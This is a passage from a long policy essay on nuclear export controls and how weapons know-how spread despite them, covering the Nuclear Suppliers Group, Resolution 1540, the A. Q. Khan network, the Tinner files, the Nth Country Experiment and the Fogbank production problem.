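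Approval to export an item also covers the minimum technology the buyer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. This is practical, since buyers would not accept a plant without instructions, but it means that every legitimate sale transfers some know-how. The buyer's staff will then learn more by using the equipment.

The guidelines are stricter for enrichment, the most sensitive technology in civilian trade. Suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, handing over the technology for designing and manufacturing established types of enrichment equipment. As under the American rules, they should also keep the buyer from copying the plant.

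The definition excludes know-how unrelated to any listed item. Neither list has an entry for nuclear weapons themselves, so the guidelines cover weapon design mainly where it involves listed dual-use equipment. Most design information is therefore left to Article I and to the secrecy laws of the countries that have it. The guidelines also exempt public information, so a supplier can follow them fully and still give a customer any amount of published material, including material that another member would have preferred to keep secret.

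### A legal duty for every country

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after the public learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology through a network. The council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution is binding on all UN members, including countries that never joined the NPT.

The resolution is mainly about "non-state actors", meaning people and organisations not acting under a government's lawful authority. Governments must not help them get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass laws forbidding them to make or acquire any. Every government must also control "related materials", which the resolution defines to include technology as well as equipment, and must have export controls, checks on who will use an export, and penalties for breaking the rules.

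Some governments objected that the council's fifteen members were legislating for everyone else. But the resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" controls and leaves each country to decide which items to list and how many officials to employ. A country with little industry and a small customs service can pass a law that satisfies the resolution's wording and then rarely enforce it.

The NSG presents its guidelines as one way to meet this duty. A government can copy the group's lists into its own law without joining. It can also formally tell the IAEA that it will follow the guidelines, but nobody in the group verifies such a declaration.

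### Missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms

Three similar groups control other military technology. None is a treaty, and each exempts public information and basic research, much as the NSG does.

The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987. VERTIC says it aims to limit the spread of missiles and other unmanned systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its guidelines for the most capable systems are stricter than the NSG's. Members should normally refuse to export these systems, and should never export the factories for making them.

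The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. It extended its controls to intangible transfers of know-how in 2002. Much of what it controls has ordinary uses in medicine and farming, so dangerous and useful knowledge overlap more than they do in warhead design.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, covers conventional arms and the widest range of dual-use goods. Its rules on technology are close to the NSG's, but they also exempt the minimum information needed for a patent application. Members do not have to consult another member before making a sale that that member refused. For some goods, they only have to report the sale afterwards. A buyer refused by one member therefore has a better chance of finding another supplier.

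### Calls, cloud storage and foreign researchers

These groups agree on principles, but national officials have to decide what counts as sending know-how abroad. In July 2025 the NSG endorsed a paper on controlling intangible transfers and lists it among its *Good Practices*. The paper is advisory, and members' laws still differ.

The European Union's dual-use regulation is directly binding in all member countries, though national authorities issue most of the licences. Under the regulation, sending controlled technology out of the EU by email or phone counts as an export, as does making it available electronically to someone outside the EU. The rule is less clear for a company that stores files on a foreign server or lets staff log in while travelling. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, complains in its *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology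 transfers* (2025) that EU countries interpret the definition of an export differently. These companies want fewer licences, but the inconsistency is also a security problem if a company can move its servers to wherever officials read the rule most loosely. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to exporters no 1159* gives official guidance on when the use of cloud services needs an export permit.

The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, so a German company can usually share controlled technology with an Iranian employee in Munich without an export licence. Technical assistance to visitors from outside the EU is an exception, and can need authorisation if it is linked to weapons of mass destruction.

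In Britain, a phone call needs a licence if the speaker reads out the relevant part of a controlled document or describes it well enough to have much the same effect, according to Fieldfisher's *Updated UK guidance on export controls*. If the technology is for a weapons of mass destruction programme, the controls also apply to transfers within Britain.

Britain also vets many foreign postgraduates before they study sensitive scientific and engineering subjects. Since 2007 they have needed a certificate from its Academic Technology Approval Scheme to get a visa. The government extended the scheme to researchers in 2021. Citizens of certain countries, including the United States, Japan and EU members, are exempt. Universities do not have to judge a student's intentions, and officials can use intelligence that no university has. But the check happens before anyone knows exactly what the student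 will learn, and it does not cover British students.

Japan has tried to consider a person's foreign ties instead of their nationality. It used to treat most foreigners as residents once they had worked in Japan or lived there for six months, after which sharing technology with them generally needed no licence. Since May 2022, sharing technology with residents under strong foreign influence, including Japanese citizens, can require a licence. The rule covers people who work for a foreign government or company, receive a large part of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. It would cover a well-paid consultant to a foreign state company, while the American rule would not if he had become an American citizen. However, universities mostly rely on researchers to declare these ties, and someone sent to acquire secrets probably would not.

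### The exception for India

In September 2008 the NSG made its most controversial decision, agreeing to let its members supply civilian nuclear facilities in India, the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India had never joined the NPT and had nuclear facilities outside safeguards, so the 1992 rule had stopped members from selling it reactors or fuel. The United States and India had announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation in July 2005.

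India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and accept an Additional Protocol for them. It had also promised to follow the NSG guidelines, support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. NSG members must report the transfers they approve. They can meet if they think it necessary, but the policy does not automatically end if India tests again.

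Supporters had a reasonable case. India already had nuclear weapons, and refusing to sell it power reactors would not change that. Under the new arrangement, inspectors gained access to more Indian plants, and India, which could become a significant supplier, agreed to control its own exports.

Critics objected that India was allowed nuclear trade without giving up its weapons, as other countries had done to receive it. They also argued that imported fuel for its power stations would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. Maletta and colleagues note that Pakistan has long complained of special treatment for India. China, which joined the NSG in 2004, agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan and said an earlier deal covered them. The United States disputed this, but its objection carried less weight once it had obtained an exception for India.

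India applied for full membership of the NSG in 2016, and China led the opposition, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. The NSG's criteria list membership of the NPT or an equivalent agreement as a factor to consider, which allows either view. India was still not a member in June 2026, when Slovakia restated its support for the application, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

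### Outsiders, delays and vetoes

Most countries do not belong to the NSG. Among those outside it, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons know-how they could pass on. Others, such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, matter because they make components or because goods pass through their ports. Resolution 1540 requires all countries to control exports, but non-members do not receive the NSG's denial notices.

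Members also adopt changes at different speeds. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told diplomats that each government chooses whether to act on changes when the group announces them each year or wait for the IAEA to publish them officially every three years. *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a rule that added changes the group had agreed in June 2019 to US dual-use regulations. The same rule covered changes from June 2022, so the United States took at least three years to adopt the earlier ones. During such delays, a buyer can look for a country that has not yet updated its list.

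The need for consensus can also weaken the rules. Several Western suppliers wanted to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Brazil considers the protocol an unfair extra burden when the nuclear powers have done so little to disarm. A 2011 compromise made the protocol a condition of sale but allowed a regional inspection arrangement as a temporary alternative, which suited Brazil and Argentina because they already had one.

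Political disputes among the members have grown. Russia and Ukraine both belong, as do the United States and China. China has sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on access to technology for peaceful uses, which passed with increasing support in 2021, 2022 and 2024 and gave critics of export controls a new forum. Maletta and colleagues describe China as the NSG member whose position is now closest to that of the Non-Aligned Movement.

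This has not stopped the group's technical work. Tropepi reported that members had agreed on changes to both lists after the plenary meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 they also finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and decided that the arrangement under review needed no change. The deadlock is clearer on political questions such as India's membership. At their 2019 plenary, members jointly called for North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. But the *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), which South Africa issued after the July meeting in Cape Town, named no country of concern and reported only that members had "exchanged perspectives" on world politics.

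South Africa's statement did not mention artificial intelligence either, nor did Tropepi when he reviewed the group's recent work in May 2026. Members may still have discussed it in private. The Australia Group has been more open about the subject. *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the Australia Group's plenary in Paris in June 2026 discussed the proliferation risks of emerging technologies, including AI.

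## How weapons knowledge spread despite the controls

Governments have obtained nuclear weapons know-how from a spy, a dishonest employee, a friendly government and ordinary companies. Each source got around a different control. A. Q. Khan's network later combined stolen designs, weapon documents from a government and goods from private firms.

### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and began working for Soviet intelligence the same year. In late 1943 he went to the United States with a British team, and from August 1944 he worked on weapon design at Los Alamos. He gave a Soviet courier detailed written accounts of the work and continued spying after he returned to Britain in 1946 to take a senior post in its nuclear programme.

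The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the design closely followed an American one. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the project a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build the plants to make fissile material, which probably limited how much time espionage could save.

Klaus Fuchs was able to pass nuclear weapons secrets to the Soviet Union because officials had cleared him to see them. British security officers approved him despite reports of his communist past, and the Americans relied on British assurances. Compartmentalisation at Los Alamos did little to limit the damage, because Fuchs needed much of what he passed on for his own job.

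Decrypted Soviet messages led investigators to Fuchs in 1949. He confessed in January 1950 and spent nine years in prison. Britain then introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators look into a candidate's background instead of only checking existing security files. Such a check would probably have uncovered Fuchs's politics, but wartime officials were short of physicists and might have hired him anyway.

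### Khan and the European centrifuge

Khan left Pakistan in 1961 to study in Europe, where he earned a doctorate in metallurgy, according to TNI's *Project Butter Factory*. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan around the end of 1975 with secret centrifuge blueprints.

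The Dutch government may have been able to stop Khan. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that he had received information that year about Khan stealing secrets. According to Dawn, Lubbers said the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more. He also said the Americans had suggested that blocking Khan's access to Urenco would be enough, Expatica reported.

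In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict because of procedural errors, and the government did not pursue the case. Dawn reported that the judge who had sentenced him later found his case files missing from the court's archive, and that Lubbers's story made her suspect somebody had lost them on purpose. Neither the story nor the missing files prove what the CIA did.

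Secrecy failed first, because a subcontractor's employee could access the designs and take them. If Lubbers is right, political will failed next. Export licensing was largely irrelevant to the theft itself, because a thief does not apply for a licence. Blackford (2005) notes in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules on technology would cover such blueprints.

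Pakistan also needed equipment, and export controls could have done more to block it. Khan bought from many suppliers, most of them European. According to Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted*, one was Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had worked with him on centrifuges and flew to Pakistan in late 1976. McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* points out that most NSG members did not yet control dual-use exports, so Pakistan could obtain important items from European and other industrial countries.

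The United States knew about Pakistan's nuclear programme and tried inconsistently to stop it. President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in 1977, restored it in 1978 and cut it off again in 1979. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2004) show that after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help and waived the sanctions as long as Pakistan did not test a weapon. In July 1982 an American envoy told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistani activities, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Aid continued because Pakistan was a key partner in the Afghan war.

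In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, under which Pakistan would lose aid if it crossed certain limits. Its sanctions took effect only in the 1990s, according to the Nuclear Museum. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### What China gave Pakistan

Khan attended Mao Zedong's funeral in September 1976 with a Pakistani delegation and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the technology he had stolen. Pakistan later helped China build an enrichment plant at Hanzhong, and China supplied Pakistan with uranium ready for enrichment, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

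China's largest known contribution came in 1982 when, according to written accounts by Khan, it gave Pakistan enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs and a blueprint for a weapon China had already tested. The Washington Post obtained the accounts, and The Daily Beast's *Pakistan's Dirty Nuclear Secret* summarised them. Khan's word alone would be weak evidence, because he had reasons to present his work as government policy. But American and British intelligence later found Chinese-language material among weapon documents that had gone from Pakistan to Libya, which supports at least his claim about the design.

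When the CIA wrote *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement* in 1979, American officials had no hard evidence that China was aiding Pakistan's nuclear program. In 1982 Chinese diplomats refused to give an "unequivocal answer" about such aid. By 1983 State Department analysts had concluded that China was helping Pakistan produce fissile material and possibly design a weapon. Chinese diplomats denied this in 1989.

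How much the design mattered is uncertain. In a 1983 estimate that Rediff (2013) quotes, American intelligence analysts judged that Pakistan could develop a weapon without Chinese help, but that Chinese design and test data "might be crucial" in giving Pakistan confidence in a weapon it had not tested. On that view, China's help mainly let Pakistan rely on a bomb without a test that would have cost it American aid.

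A government can share its own secrets without breaking its secrecy laws or applying for an export licence. The NPT did not forbid the transfer either, because China had not joined it. The Chinese government lacked the political will to stop it, and so to some extent did the US government, which wanted China's cooperation and hoped to sell it reactors.

China joined the NPT in 1992, so the same transfer would now break the treaty, but inspectors have no routine way to detect one government giving another a set of documents. In 1995, a Chinese firm sold Pakistan components for enriching uranium. The National Security Archive suggests the central government may not have controlled the sale.

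### What Iraq bought before 1991

Iraq's secret weapons programme obtained large quantities of equipment, materials and technology from Western companies. Many supplier governments did not require licences for the dual-use goods it wanted, as was also the case with Pakistan. According to Blackford, Iraq also ran an elaborate operation in the 1980s to disguise what its purchases were for, so even an honest company might not have known.

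*Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, by Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, describes all known cases in which countries diverted foreign nuclear supplies to weapons as export control failures. In Iraq's case, much of the failure was in the rules themselves, which did not require licences for some exports and so gave customs officers no requirement to enforce.

War and inspections ended Iraq's weapons programme before it finished a bomb, and export controls deserve little of the credit. The UN embargo imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 did stop some supplies. That year Jordan impounded goods that Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supplied Khan since the 1970s, had sent to Iraq's centrifuge programme.

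The NSG's dual-use controls of 1992 and its later catch-all rule would have required licences for many of Iraq's purchases, but they might not have exposed the whole programme. Blackford notes that members did not routinely tell one another about exports they approved. A buyer who spread orders across several countries could therefore look harmless to each of them.

### Khan becomes a supplier

Khan later turned his suppliers into a network that sold centrifuge designs, prototypes, parts, manufacturing know-how and training, as well as documents on making a nuclear weapon. Its customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea, and it approached Iraq and South Africa. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, count more than 50 key participants.

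Khan's closest associate was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who lived in Malaysia. Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco, supplied goods and expertise. Judges later heard evidence that Tahir had paid the Tinners 22.5 million Swiss francs.

How much Pakistan's government knew remains disputed. Khan confessed on television in 2004 to passing nuclear secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but later claimed he had followed government orders. Albright and Rietz give this claim little credibility. They think Khan acted without authority in Libya and Iran, and went beyond what the government had approved in North Korea.

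### What Libya got for its money

Libya's dealings with Khan lasted almost twenty years, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). In January 1984 Khan offered to sell centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who declined because Libya lacked the industry and skilled people to use it. After meetings between 1989 and 1991, Libya bought information on an early centrifuge model, but Libyan officials felt it was not worth the price. A UN embargo in 1992 held up the rest of the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told inspectors that they had seen and received some of this equipment.

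Libya returned to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. By its own account, it first ran one successfully in October 2000. It then ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type and later raised the order to 10,000. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but some essential ones never came.

In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on designing and manufacturing a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked with them and concluded that the country was not capable of making weapon components. Libya said it had never produced enriched uranium. American intelligence analysts had earlier described the programme as badly led and "highly unlikely" to produce a weapon within ten years, according to *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence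 Indicates* (Burr, 2013).

Libya had also bought designs outside Khan's network. In 1986 engineers drew up detailed plans for four nuclear facilities, including one to extract plutonium from used fuel. They told the IAEA they had known that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but had not known who the client was. An intermediary passed the plans to Libya. One government told the agency that nobody had issued a licence to export such technology to Libya. The plans lacked their most sensitive parts, and Libya never built the facilities.

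Khan's other customers achieved more. Iran nearly completed a large enrichment plant at Natanz before the IAEA knew about it, and later enriched uranium on an industrial scale. North Korea revealed a centrifuge plant in 2010, which the National Security Archive says raised questions about Khan's contribution. But North Korea already had plutonium, another fissile material, from a reactor it had acquired ostensibly for research.

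### The controls Khan's suppliers faced

Libya's centrifuge programme got its know-how from one source, while intermediaries had companies in several countries make the equipment. The IAEA listed 13 countries with companies or other entities involved in making and shipping the equipment: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Many of these countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Controls differed at each main point in the supply chain.

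| Place | Part in supplying Libya | Controls | Why they did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs and prototypes from Khan's laboratory | No NPT or NSG obligations | The government did not stop Khan |
| Switzerland | Parts from the Tinners' companies | Export licences required | Some parts apparently left without licences |
| Malaysia | Thousands of centrifuge parts from one factory | NPT member with a nuclear licensing law | The law did not cover the parts |
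| South Africa | Equipment for the enrichment plant | NSG rules, and a licence needed even to possess the equipment | Officials did not know about the factory |
| Dubai | Storage and onward shipment | Little clear duty to check goods in transit | Nobody had to find out where the goods were going |

Malaysia had capable manufacturers but no suitable export law. When a company there called SCOPE made centrifuge parts, Malaysian police concluded that it had broken no national law. They also argued that the NPT did not cover the parts because the treaty does not list them. Blackford disagrees, but the treaty's wording is vague enough to allow the argument. The police also pointed out, fairly, that companies in European NSG countries had taken part.

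South Africa had the laws that Malaysia lacked but didn't enforce them well enough to stop the work. Its government allowed a company to send a Spanish-made machine tool to Dubai, although the tool was on the NSG's dual-use list, and it later turned up in Libya. In September 2004 South African police seized eleven shipping containers of centrifuge equipment before it left the country, but only after foreign investigations had alerted them.

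### How investigators exposed the network

Intelligence agencies exposed the network with help from people inside it. In June 2003 the Tinners signed a contract with a CIA front company, which included a payment of $1 million. Friedrich Tinner told a Swiss court that they began cooperating that year, though some press reports said Urs had started working for the CIA in 2000 or 2001.

On 4 October 2003 authorities in the Italian port of Taranto seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya from the ship BBC China. Many of the parts came from SCOPE. On 19 December Libya announced it was giving up its weapons programme. Many people credit the seizure with persuading Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to reveal more, but he had already been negotiating with the United States and Britain, so it probably wasn't the only reason.

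Most members of the network received light punishments or none. Pakistan pardoned Khan and kept him under house arrest for several years. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charge. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, who had organised part of the work in South Africa, to five and a half years, of which he served two. Two of his associates in South Africa received sentences of up to 18 years but mostly served house arrest. *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011), from the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, described the German and South African punishments as "lengthy prison sentences", although the men spent less time in prison than the courts had announced.

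### Whether later rules would have caught Khan

Security Council Resolution 1540 addressed the gaps in Malaysia, Pakistan and Dubai by requiring every country to control nuclear exports. Pakistan passed an export control law in 2004 and Malaysia did so in 2010. SCOPE would now need a licence to export the same parts from Malaysia, and exporting them without one would be a crime. Officials would still have to recognise the parts, which a factory could describe as ordinary industrial components.

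The Additional Protocol would have required Malaysia to report SCOPE's exports to the IAEA. But South Africa, where the protocol was already in force, did not know it had anything to report. In 2005 the NSG agreed that suppliers should consider whether a buyer's country has effective export controls. Such a rule might have made Spain or another supplier more careful about sending a machine tool to a country that would let it go to Dubai.

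Catch-all rules have had some success. In 2003 Germany stopped a shipment to North Korea of metal tubing that fell below the threshold for the NSG's list, because it concluded that North Korea would use the tubing in centrifuges.

A case from the same year shows how a buyer can get around such rules. Asher Karni, a trader in South Africa, allegedly asked a French company for dual-use components for Pakistan and learned that he would need a licence. He then ordered them from an American company, giving the destination as South Africa, which did not require a licence. The French company had not formally refused a sale, so France had no refusal to report to other governments. American investigators, acting on a tip, disabled the components before they were shipped.

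Together, these reforms would make a network like Khan's slower and more dangerous to run. They would do much less to stop a senior scientist who passes on designs with his government's protection, because that government would have to enforce the law against him.

### The files in Switzerland

Much of the network's sensitive information was stored electronically, which the IAEA warned made it easier to use and spread. The agency found it especially disturbing that the files included information on weapon design. Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general, said in October 2006 that plans for both centrifuges and nuclear weapons could fit on a single CD-ROM.

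Swiss police seized a large amount of material from the Tinners in November 2004. In spring 2006, IAEA experts found about 200 pages of nuclear weapon plans in it, according to *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion. The justice minister first heard about the plans that July, from the American attorney general. American officials later explained that Khan had arranged for plans from Pakistan's weapons programme to be digitised, and that the Tinners had brought copies to Switzerland. In October 2006, Swiss officials realised that the family still had the originals of the seized data, so the police searched again.

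The United States asked Switzerland to give the plans to one of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, and offered to take them itself and let Swiss prosecutors use them. It also pressed Switzerland not to reveal or prosecute the Tinners' work for the CIA. In November 2007 the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of all the evidence seized from the family, not just the weapon plans. Albright and Rietz put the total at about 900,000 files.

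Swissinfo reported that in May 2008 Pascal Couchepin, a member of the Swiss government, told the public that the NPT did not allow Switzerland to keep the weapon plans and that terrorists or another state might obtain them. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion found no compelling reason in international law to keep prosecutors from using the plans as evidence, and called destroying them disproportionate. There had been no serious security alert in the sixteen months after the justice ministry learned of the plans, and the government could have guarded them better.

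Copies of some Tinner documents survived the destruction. In December 2008 a prosecutor came across 39 binders of them in his office's archive, including some about building nuclear weapons. The police had made the copies in 2006, before anyone planned to destroy the evidence, and the office had forgotten about them, according to the Commissions de gestion's *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010).

The surviving evidence helped prosecutors rebuild the case. In September 2012 the Tinners pleaded guilty to breaking Swiss law on war material by helping Libya's weapons programme. Urs received 50 months in prison and Marco 41, which they had already served before the trial. Their father received a suspended sentence. Officials then destroyed the remaining copies under IAEA supervision, except for a few documents on enrichment that the agency kept, as Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*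 reported.

The Swiss could destroy only the copies of the bomb designs that they found. UN officials could not rule out that someone had already shared the designs, according to The New York Sun's *Pakistan Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Bomb Designs*. After the trial, Albright and Rietz wrote that the Tinners were suspected of still having secret centrifuge and weapon designs.

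## What documents leave out

If someone still has copies of the Tinners' designs, the danger depends on how much written information helps a person build a weapon. Secrecy laws and export controls on technical data mostly protect written information. An American experiment in the 1960s found that a few good physicists could design a weapon without secret documents. Studies of real programmes suggest that turning a design into a weapon is much harder.

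### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of other countries would follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The next spring, the Livermore laboratory in California began a secret experiment to find out how hard it would be for a newcomer to design a weapon. The laboratory was interested in what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do using only unclassified technology (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

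The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently earned doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use any unclassified literature and technical help, including time on the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid secret information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), they still received Q clearances, because under the born-secret doctrine any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data.

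The supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that no committee member could accidentally reveal, by raising an eyebrow, whether the physicists were on the right track. This was a sensible precaution, since such a hint would have worked like the "negative guidance" that Ullman said American officials gave the French.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took three, though the physicists worked on it only part-time. They finished their final draft in December 1966, and the design underwent a "hypothetical test", with no explosion, in April 1967. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapon designer who edited the report on the experiment, told them their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang". The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources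 could develop a credible weapon.

Dobson and Selden presented their work to the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in the style of a television news programme. Frank told these audiences that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. Reviewers removed the whole bibliography from the version of the report that the government has since released. They appear to have applied the compilation rule, since anyone could read the listed publications but the government does not want to reveal which ones helped.

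### What the experiment left untested

The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and fissile material, and an appendix to their report named the material as the major expense. Their plans were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but nobody built anything from them. The experiment therefore tested only the paper stage of what was already thought to be the easiest part of a weapons programme.

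The physicists were not typical either. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and said that these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers and its library of unclassified reports. They recorded some "possible security leaks", both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so they may have had some secret information.

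In other ways, the experiment may have made the task look harder than it was. The physicists passed over a quicker approach partly because they found a more difficult one more interesting. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. A real government could also assign far more than two or three people. But the physicists did not think they could have designed a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

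Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to pass on. After the war, he recalled, people commonly believed instead that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper.

### MacKenzie and Spinardi on tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies this idea to disarmament. It argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in "an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A later government could still build them, but would have to relearn much of the work instead of looking it up. A country that has never had weapon designers is in a similar position.

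MacKenzie and Spinardi drew part of their evidence from interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. By the 1990s these laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs, known as codes, which could run to a million lines. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi reported that the designers were emphatic that the codes did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers, and according to Dennis, the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one. Between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the codes' predictions rather than to try out a particular weapon.

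These interviews should be read with some caution, because experts have reasons to stress how hard they are to replace, especially when their field is shrinking, as weapon design was after the Cold War. The interviewees were also describing how to maintain and improve an advanced arsenal, and a country building its first bomb can settle for a much less advanced weapon.

The history of other programmes is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what designers think of their own work. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet physicists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also first tried to copy the American bomb, which several British scientists had worked on. The British programme too took longer than the Manhattan Project,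 and it ended up with a significantly different design.

However, the time to a first test depends on everything a programme has to do. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. It's therefore impossible to tell how much of the four years the Soviet physicists spent relearning skills that Fuchs's documents had left out.

Livermore's early history does not have that problem. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and they had the support of American industry. Their first two tests failed, and Dennis recounts that one explosion left the test tower standing. But Livermore wanted its weapons to be completely different from Los Alamos's, so the documents did not describe what it was building. More experienced designers might also have failed with such new ideas.

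Dennis also thinks that China's gift of a weapon design and uranium did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. This is compatible with the 1983 American estimate, since a proven design may give a government confidence in an untested bomb without saving its engineers much time.

### Where practical skill comes from

A government that wants to limit the spread of tacit skills has to pay attention to where scientists work and train. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for projects to keep unemployed weapons scientists from selling their expertise abroad. Carrigan points out that the feared exodus to would-be nuclear states never happened. The projects made slow progress, so they probably weren't the only reason.

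Carrigan's explanation is that these states were not looking for foreigners. Countries that built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost always relied on their own scientists, and many of the first generation had trained abroad. While American officials worried about who was leaving Russia, Russia was training hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. There may be exceptions. Dennis cites a 2011 IAEA report and later commentary suggesting that a former Soviet weapons scientist had instructed Iranian engineers.

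If Carrigan is right, controls on training and technical assistance may matter more than controls on documents. They are also harder to design, because most foreign training concerns peaceful technology, and both the host country and the student may be unaware that the student will later work on a weapon.

### The trouble with Fogbank

Even a country with a large arsenal can have trouble repeating its own work. Fogbank is a secret material in some American warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The United States stopped making it in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant, but NNSA later needed more to refurbish the W76.

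In 2000 NNSA considered a substitute for Fogbank that would be cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its review of an earlier refurbishment programme, NNSA had itself warned against reasoning that "we did it before so we can do it again". In March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches of the new Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" missed the deadline, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) put the extra cost at $69 million. About a third of this went on fixing production, and the rest paid for developing a substitute and keeping an assembly plant on standby.

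GAO said that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", and blamed poor record-keeping in the 1980s and the departure of nearly all the experienced staff. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied ever losing the recipe but admitted that the loss of experienced people had made it harder to rebuild production.

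Management also contributed to the delay. NNSA planned to practise in a small pilot plant but temporarily diverted the money to other warheads. It then opened the full plant about a year late, and GAO noted that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours arms reductions, read the audit as showing that bad planning mattered at least as much as a lack of trained staff.

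People also had political reasons to emphasise one cause or the other. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, some had used the Fogbank problem to argue that the United States should design new warheads. The group concluded instead that NNSA only had to give production enough attention.

Even by NNSA's account, the US government had trouble restarting a process it had used in the 1980s, despite its decades of experience. But by spring 2008, about a year after discovering the bad batches, it was making Fogbank successfully. The case is good evidence that losing skilled people causes delay, though it does little to show that a determined organisation can't recover.

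### Bad management as a barrier

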